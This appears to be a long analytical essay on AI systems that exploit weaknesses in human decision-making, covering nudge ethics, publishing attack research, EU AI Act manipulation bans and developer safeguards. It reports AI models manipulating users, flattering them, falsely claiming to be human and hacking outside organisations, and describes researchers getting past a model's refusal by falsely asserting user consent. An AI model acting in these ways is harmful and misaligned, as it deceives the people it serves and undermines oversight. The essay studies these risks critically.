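People who agree that a bias harms those who have it still disagree about what a well-meaning helper should do. A *nudge* uses the bias for the person's own good. For example, an employer might enrol everyone in a pension plan unless they opt out, relying on many people to do nothing. A *boost* tries to strengthen the person's own judgement, for example by teaching people to read medical statistics.

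Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) propose telling a nudge from a boost by stopping the intervention and seeing whether its effect lasts. When a nudge stops, behaviour goes back to what it was before, but the effect of a successful boost should last. By this criterion, the training with enhanced pictures of moths and skin lesions was a boost, because people did better on ordinary pictures afterwards, at least for as long as the experiment followed them. Nobody has checked what users of the barking cartoon dog would do without it.

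The best argument for boosts, which build people's decision-making skills, is that companies nudge people too. A pension default relies on inertia to help with one decision at one employer, but the same inertia keeps people paying for subscriptions they don't use. Hertwig, in *Boosting good decisions*, describes competence as a counterweight to commercial nudging. People can use a skill even in a shop whose owner has no interest in their welfare. A boost also needs their cooperation, so they can refuse it.

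*The ethics of boost* (Bovens, 2025) replies to *Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025), a defence of boosting. One of Bovens's examples is an infographic about breast cancer screening that shows numbers of people instead of percentages, as boosters recommend.

| Out of 200 women | With screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Die of breast cancer | 3 | 4 |
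| Go through treatment and survive | 12 | 8 |
| Have a cancer that never troubles them, and never learn of it | 0 | 3 |

Screening therefore saves one woman and puts three through treatment they didn't need. The British health service declined to publish the infographic, though its leaflet gives the main figures in words. Bovens wonders whether the service feared that women would skip screening, and suggests that a health service might reasonably "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

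This is a real conflict, but the example doesn't settle it. Bovens gives no evidence that the infographic would deter anyone. A woman who understood the figures and declined screening might also be making a reasonable choice, since she may care more about avoiding needless treatment than about lowering her risk of dying by one in 200.

Bovens makes a better argument, based on the idea of a licence. People can nudge themselves, for instance with an app that interrupts mindless scrolling, or ask a spouse to serve smaller portions. They remain in charge because they gave permission. Bovens thinks voters can give an elected government a similar licence, provided its nudges are transparent and easy to resist.

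Some influence is unavoidable because somebody has to choose a default, as supporters of nudging also point out, but this doesn't justify every default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into one another but aren't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, a company that has to set a default can base it on what customers would choose with more time, rather than on what they will fail to notice.

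### Six practical tests

These disputes suggest six questions to ask about any system that uses what it has learned about people's weaknesses.

1. Whose goal does it serve? The person's own goal counts for more than what someone else thinks is good for them.
2. Did the person consent, either to this influence or to influence of this general kind?
3. Would it still work if the person knew about it?
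4. Does it leave the person more able to choose well without it?
5. Who pays when it makes a mistake?
6. Can the person stop it, and do they know that they can?

The table applies them to five cases. In the nudge, an employer enrols staff in a savings plan without mentioning that it is relying on their inertia. In a *phishing drill*, an employer sends staff a harmless imitation of a fraudulent email to see who clicks.

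| | Selfish trustee | Fair trustee | Hidden savings nudge | Phishing drill | Decoy for intruders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal? | The trustee's | An even split chosen by the designer | The saver's, if they want to save more | The employer's, and partly the staff's | The network owner's |
| Consent? | To the experiment, not the steering | To the experiment, not the steering | No | Possible in general terms | No |
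| Works when disclosed? | Unlikely | Probably, and perhaps better | Often, if people like the default | The email no, the lesson yes | Only in part |
| More able to choose? | Warier at best | No | No | Yes, if teaching follows | No |
| Who pays for errors? | The investor | Either player | The saver | Staff, if clicks lead to punishment | Innocent users who touch it |
| Can they stop it? | Yes, by not investing | Yes, by not investing | Only if they know about it | Usually not | An intruder can leave, a wrongly blocked employee needs an appeal |

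Whether a hidden savings nudge protects or manipulates people depends heavily on whether it leads them into choices that are bad for them. Automatic enrolment raises the number of people who save, but it treats everyone alike. Someone who saves £100 at 3% interest while owing £100 on a credit card at 20% is £17 worse off after a year than if they had paid off the card. An employer could prevent many of these errors by explaining the default and asking people about their debts, which would also address the concerns about consent and disclosure.

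A phishing drill has to deceive people when they open the email, but it needn't be manipulative, because staff can agree beforehand to occasional drills and learn the truth straight afterwards. Experimenters who deceive people do something similar. Akbulut and colleagues ended their tests with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood it. A drill that leads to discipline and no teaching helps the employer find careless staff but does little for the staff themselves.

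The decoy does badly on most of the questions, yet few people would feel sorry for the intruder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Most philosophers would accept this, but many would prefer a method without manipulation if it worked equally well. Networks can offer such a method. In Ghifiardi's experiment, closing a leak stopped the thefts as well as bait did, so the reason to use bait instead is to catch the thief. That reason applies only to intruders, not to curious employees.

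Whether an influence survives disclosure is the easiest of the six questions to measure, but it is also the easiest to misread. When Smith and colleagues showed people the chatbot's tactics, most of its influence disappeared, which is good evidence that the influence depended on concealment. However, an influence that survives disclosure can still be objectionable, as nagging is. For a system that claims to protect people, the most informative question is probably whether it leaves them more able to choose, and few of the experiments measured that.

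### Is the technology neutral?

Dezfouli and colleagues wrote that "exactly the same framework" can be used for cooperative ends. Their selfish and fair trustees support this, at least for the training method, because only the reward used to train them differed.

An investor who believed that the fair trustee would even out the totals would do best to send all 20 units. Openness would therefore help the fair trustee reach its goal, because larger investments make the totals easier to balance. If investors knew the selfish trustee's goal, they would have no reason to send anything in the last round and less reason to trust it before then. Nobody told the investors either trustee's goal, so this is only a prediction from the rules of the game. But it suggests that only some objectives need to be concealed, and an auditor could look for those.

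The method also makes it easier to steer people than to help them choose better, even for a designer who means well. A record of choices shows what people picked, but not whether they understood the options, regretted the choice, or could have managed without help. A designer can write "picks the left square" as a reward in one line, whereas a reward for leaving people better at choosing would need a later test with the program switched off.

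Two systems with the same stated goal could treat people very differently, because designers choose more than the goal. Carroll and colleagues note that planning over a longer period gives a system more opportunities to manipulate, since no recommender can get someone addicted in a single step. Designers can shorten that period, limit what the system may do, or penalise it for changing people. They can also train it on a model in which its actions have no effect on, say, a user's mood, so that it never learns to influence that mood.

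### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

A manipulator with many targets needs to succeed with only a few of them. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The defender also has to avoid false alarms that block good advice, a constraint the attacker doesn't face.

People are also harder to correct than software. A company can send the same update to every copy of a program overnight, but nobody can do this for a habit as useful as repeating a choice that was just rewarded. A company or regulator can instead change the setting that makes the habit exploitable, for instance by requiring subscribers to confirm each renewal. Bovens cites a worry that training and nudging individuals can crowd out such changes, since politicians and business leaders like to pass the responsibility to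 individuals.

Defenders have some advantages of their own. People who want protection can say what they were trying to achieve and, weeks later, whether they regret what they did. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on a service next month and, after their tastes have changed, whether they approve of the change. A manipulator can't easily ask such questions without revealing its aim. Defenders can also work openly and let others find their mistakes. The conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories still worked when people knew that the AI would try to change their minds.

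The organisations with the best data for detecting manipulation are often the ones suspected of it. Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely let outsiders study their recommender systems, since evidence of manipulation would damage the company. When Twitter published parts of its recommendation algorithm, it withheld the trained weights, which an audit for manipulation would need most. So the defenders' advantage in data is mainly theoretical until somebody requires companies to share their records or persuades users to donate their own.

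### Whether to publish methods of attack

Dezfouli and colleagues open their paper with the motto "What I cannot efficiently break, I cannot understand." They argue that people have to understand the vulnerabilities of human choice to detect attacks and perhaps avoid them. They also note that advertisers, confidence tricksters and politicians have long tried to manipulate decisions, so withholding the research wouldn't keep the idea from those who want it. The researchers put their anonymised data online, and these records of people playing with and without an adversary are what someone would need to build an audit like the one George and colleagues propose.

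Musaffar and colleagues give a similar reason for describing how an assistant can mislead a team. They say that safeguards depend on knowing how much damage such an assistant can do, and that cheaper computing, more data and widely available models have made malicious agents easier to deploy than ever. Akbulut and colleagues released their testing materials so that others could use the same evaluation.

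As attacks require fewer resources, the case for publishing them grows stronger because defences are more urgent, but so does the case against, because more people could follow a published recipe. Publishing helps defenders only if somebody then builds the defence. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test one, and the language models that Musaffar and colleagues tried were misled too.

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker first and publish once a fix is ready. This practice doesn't work well for flaws in human judgement, because there is no maker to tell and a fix may never be ready. An app's operator could change its design, but every other app could still exploit the same weakness.

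The harm from publishing a method depends on who could use it. A criminal would have little use for the two-squares adversary, which needs control over someone's rewards for 100 choices in a row. Companies with such control also have the staff and logs to develop the method privately, so secrecy would mainly stop their customers and regulators from learning about it. A tested script for winning a stranger's trust by text is more dangerous, because one person with a phone could use it the same day. It therefore seems reasonable to publish what works and how to measure it, but to hold back finished scripts and trained agents until someone has tested a defence against them. This would make the results harder for other researchers to check, unless they could get the withheld material on request.

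## Laws, company thresholds and technical safeguards

Withholding a finished script does not stop a company that can write its own. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law meant to restrain such companies. Two prohibitions in its Article 5 deal with manipulation, and both have applied since February 2025.

### The European ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) bans certain techniques regardless of the target, while Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting certain groups by any technique. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the conditions for each ban. A system breaks the law only if it meets all the conditions in one column.

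| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Selling, supplying or using an AI system | The same |
| Means | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | Material distortion, through an appreciably reduced ability to make an informed decision | Material distortion |
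| Result | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

*Subliminal* techniques work outside a person's awareness, like an image shown too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The European Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed to add the other two to the ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

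Under the European Commission's reading, a system can act "purposefully" even if no person intended it to manipulate anyone. It can meet this condition if it learned to manipulate from its training data, or because human raters approved of manipulation. The therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues would probably qualify, although nobody had told it to look for gullible users. The Commission exempts incidental behaviour if the company took suitable precautions.

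The legal idea of a vulnerability is much narrower than the cognitive one. The tendency to repeat rewarded choices falls outside Article 5(1)(b) because nearly everyone has it. Loneliness also falls outside it, because the Commission regards loneliness as something anyone may experience. An app that exploited lonely adults could therefore break the law only under Article 5(1)(a). Being over-indebted, even briefly, can count as an economic situation under Article 5(1)(b).

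The third condition is that people take a decision they would otherwise not have taken. Authorities normally ask how the system would affect an average member of the group it targets. That test would miss a chatbot that misleads 2% of its users and treats the rest well. The Commission therefore lets authorities consider the effect on particular individuals when the manipulation is closely tailored.

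Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should weigh how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it builds up or can be reversed. But the effect on each individual must also be material, so an app that tricked a million people out of €10 each might escape the ban. European consumer law fits such a case better because it forbids misleading and aggressive selling whether or not the harm is significant.

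### What the Commission exempts

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes a lawful persuader as someone who is open about the aim, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate it. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI tailors it to a customer's preferences.

Consent can make an otherwise suspect technique acceptable. The Commission's examples include a language course that uses subliminal cues with the learner's knowledge and agreement. Therapists may also use such cues to treat mental illness, if they follow medical standards and have the patient's explicit consent.

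Other examples are allowed because they cause no serious harm. A phishing drill may exploit employees' biases without their knowledge, because the deception is temporary and teaches them something. A chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because any discomfort is brief and the health benefits outweigh it. The Commission does not mention consent in the smoking example, so the ban seems to allow hidden influence that serves a person's health, though many philosophers would still call that manipulation.

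The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because violating them carries the highest fines.

### A companion app under the test

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot for €15 a month and trains it to keep people subscribed. Four versions of the product show how the conditions work together.

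| Version | Technique or vulnerability | Distorted decisions | Significant harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and attentive, easy to cancel | None | No | No | Allowed |
| Learned to say it will be heartbroken if the user cancels | Manipulative | Yes, some users stay for months | Probably not, at €15 a month | Outside Article 5, perhaps unfair under consumer law |
| The same, but some users give up their friends and become suicidal | Manipulative | Yes | Yes | Banned under 5(1)(a), if the harm was foreseeable |
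| The same, aimed at 13-year-olds | Age | Yes | Likely, since the threshold is lower for children | Banned under 5(1)(b) |

The second and third versions could be the same program with different effects on users, and the company may not know those effects on the day of release. The Commission therefore asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and tried to prevent it. That will be hard to judge when the harm is psychological. Kirk and colleagues detected no effect of warm chatbots on emotional health over a month, so a company could run a similar trial and honestly report that it found nothing wrong.

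A companion that claims to be human may also deceive its users. *The Ticker Tape*, by Phillips, records a character on Character.ai answering "Yes, I am" when asked in November 2026 whether it was human. Since August 2026, companies have had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI. An on-screen notice reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission accepts that it may sometimes fail to prevent it.

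### Who enforces the ban

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €140,000.

The Act assigned enforcement to national authorities, which many governments were slow to set up. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

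In July 2026 the EU moved part of the enforcement work to the Commission's AI Office. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the office can enter business premises, copy records, demand access to an AI system, order a company to keep its data, and appoint outside auditors. Members of the public can complain to the office directly. If a national authority asks the office to act, the office has four months to say whether it will.

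These powers have applied since August 2026. They cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including some systems used by financial institutions. A national supervisor might therefore still oversee a bank whose chatbot promoted the worse of two funds.

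*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff in July 2026. In its first known inquiries under the new powers, the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The manipulation ban is therefore largely untested, and companies still have to guess how much harm counts as significant.

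### Rules on companions in Europe and elsewhere

Lawmakers have found it easier to regulate particular features of companion chatbots than to define manipulation. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which is not yet law. The act would require companies to avoid designs likely to make minors emotionally dependent. It would also, by default, bar chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

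Without the exception, a chatbot could forget that a child talked about suicide the night before. Roeingh also notes that the proposed article doesn't expressly deal with training, even though the way a model is trained can make it warm and agreeable.

In the United States, the main rules on AI companions come from the states. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and must remind users they know are minors to take a break every three hours. Users who are harmed can sue companies directly. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) also lists statutes in New York and Connecticut, and settlements in five wrongful-death cases.

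An earlier draft of the California bill would have required companies to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators dropped that requirement. It was the closest any of these laws came to regulating the timing of rewards, although it would not have covered RaCaS, which rewarded people at regular intervals.

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, the United Kingdom's competition authority has been able since April 2025 to fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for unfair practices that change what an average consumer decides to buy. The Act also provides for reminders before subscriptions renew, which would help with the inattention measured by Einav and colleagues, whatever the seller intended.

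China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid designs that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. In December 2025 the country's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It is easy to check whether a chatbot gives the reminder, but a chatbot can exploit someone's trust in much less than two hours.

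### How AI developers treat the risk

The AI Act also places duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can meet them. Every company that signs the Code's safety chapter must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code describes this manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

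Signatories must define levels of risk in advance and decide which are acceptable. If a model's risk is too high, they must either add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict, withdraw or not release it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the makers of such models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

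Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm. Before the general release of such a model, the company would have to review a written case that its safeguards were adequate. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

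Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities and could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. The April 2025 version removed persuasion from the list. OpenAI now tracks only dangers that meet several criteria, including that the harm is immediate or can't be undone. It said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using them for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

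Anthropic also sets no threshold for persuasion in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, saying the capability isn't yet well enough understood. Its September 2025 usage policy instead forbids particular uses, including fraud, covert influence operations and voter targeting. The company can restrict or close the accounts of customers who break these rules.

| Rules | What they examine | What happens when the line is crossed |
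|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The risk from a model | More safeguards, or no release, restriction or withdrawal |
| Google DeepMind | The model's capability | A safety review before general release |
| OpenAI | How people use the model, and how it behaves | Action against misuse, but no capability threshold |
| Anthropic | How people use the model | Restricted or closed accounts |

OpenAI reasonably distinguishes persuasion from pandemics and cyberattacks, since the effects of persuasion usually build up slowly, which leaves time to respond. But the harm can still be large, and rules about misuse barely address harm that no user intended. OpenAI finished releasing its flattering version of GPT-4o ten days after it published the new framework. Tracking persuasion might not have helped, since the old tests measured how well a model could change opinions, not how much it flattered people.

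A threshold also depends on good measurement. In Google DeepMind's finance studies, a model with a covert goal changed far more minds than one-sided cards did. Neither the company's definition nor the Code gives a number that an outsider could use to judge whether such a gap is "substantial". Both apply to powerful general models, but AISI researchers trained a small open model to persuade as well as much larger ones. Article 5 sets no minimum size, so using even a ten-unit network could violate it.

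### Consent and the Reddit experiment

Manipulation is difficult to measure outside the laboratory because people who know exactly what is coming may behave differently. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception if the study is valuable enough, no honest method would work, and the procedure isn't likely to cause severe distress. Researchers must also explain the deception as early as they reasonably can and let participants withdraw their data.

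In April 2025 the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had experimented on its members. For about four months, the researchers' accounts had posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments, although the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts claimed personal experiences, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another model first guessed the target's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts.

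Nobody had agreed to take part. The researchers argued that the subject was important, that people had to be unaware for the test to be realistic, and that they had read every comment before posting it. But at least part of the question could be studied without deceiving anyone about who was talking to them. OpenAI had already tested models on arguments from the same forum by showing the models' replies to paid raters, without posting anything. Such a test can't measure how people respond to a stranger in a real argument.

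The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Afterwards the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the committee promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

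The AI Act might not prevent a repeat of the Reddit experiment. It exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the European Commission gives studies of subliminal and deceptive stimuli as an example of permitted work. A separate exemption for testing products before they go on sale does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Companies that use the Act's special procedure for such tests must obtain free and informed consent. The Reddit experiment would not have met that standard, although Zurich is outside the EU and most of the experiment took place before the ban applied.

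### Which safeguards can tell users apart

Someone building a phishing drill and someone planning a real phishing attack may ask an AI model for the same email. The EU's newest prohibition, on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, handles a similar problem by setting different rules for providers and users. Under the rule, which Jarovsky quotes, a provider whose system is not intended for such images is liable if they are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the safeguards are inadequate. A user is liable only for using the system to produce them. The manipulation ban doesn't distinguish between providers and users in this way, so much depends on technical controls.

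| Control | What it examines | Can it separate protective from harmful use? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | A model's behaviour and effects | No |
| Limits on personal data | What a system may know | Only if the rule names permitted purposes |
| Restricted access to models of choice | Who receives the model | Only if someone checks applicants and their purposes |
| Logging and outside audit | Objectives, use and results | Yes, but mostly afterwards |
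| Refusal | The words of a request | Partly, because users can lie |

Tests before release can show that a model manipulates people, or that it could, but they can't directly show that it breaks Article 5, which applies to significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues look for smaller effects because causing real harm to volunteers would be unethical. A company that finds a problem can fix it or delay the release, but either step affects people who would use the model to protect others as well as those who would use it to harm them.

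Limits on personal data would leave manipulators with less information to use. SOMI's *When AI Becomes Your Child’s Best Friend* cites a Dutch survey of about 1,100 people aged 16 to 34, in which 23% of AI users sometimes shared more with a chatbot than with the person closest to them. But the experiments suggest that limits would weaken steering without stopping it. In the two-squares task, the best fixed schedule ignored people's choices and still had about three quarters of the effect of the programs that reacted to them. In the political experiments, tailoring arguments to the person added little.

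The same limits would also hinder people trying to detect manipulation. The audit that George and colleagues propose, for example, needs each user's record of choices. A law could let auditors use these records and forbid the sales department from using them, but someone would then have to check who is using them.

Restricting access to models of human choice looks even less promising. Centaur is already available to download, the two-squares adversary needed only a tiny network, and RaCaS needed no fitted model. A restriction would mainly hinder outside researchers, because large companies can fit models to their own customers. Restricting access makes more sense for a finished adversary trained on a particular service, because an attacker could use it at once.

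Logging and outside audits are the best way to tell what purpose a system serves. For example, an auditor could have told the selfish trustee from the fair one immediately by reading their reward functions. The AI Office can now demand this kind of access. Where exploitation is a side effect of training for approval, an auditor will also need records of how the system treated different users, and those records are sensitive. Hardly anyone has been able to carry out such audits, so there is little evidence yet on how often they would catch manipulation.

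Refusal depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o nearly always agreed to promote a theory, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it. A model can refuse an openly harmful request, but it can't check whether the explanation given for a request is true. The Zurich researchers told their model that the Reddit users had given informed consent and that it needn't worry about ethics. Neither the model nor the company that supplied it could tell that the users had not consented.

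Stricter refusals would stop some people who lie, but they would also stop honest trainers, auditors and researchers who need examples of manipulation. A provider could instead lift a refusal for customers who prove who they are and what they are doing. A firm that runs phishing drills could show a contract with the employer, and a university could show its ethics approval. The ethics approval would have been a useful check in Zurich only if the provider had read its conditions and asked whether the researchers were following them.
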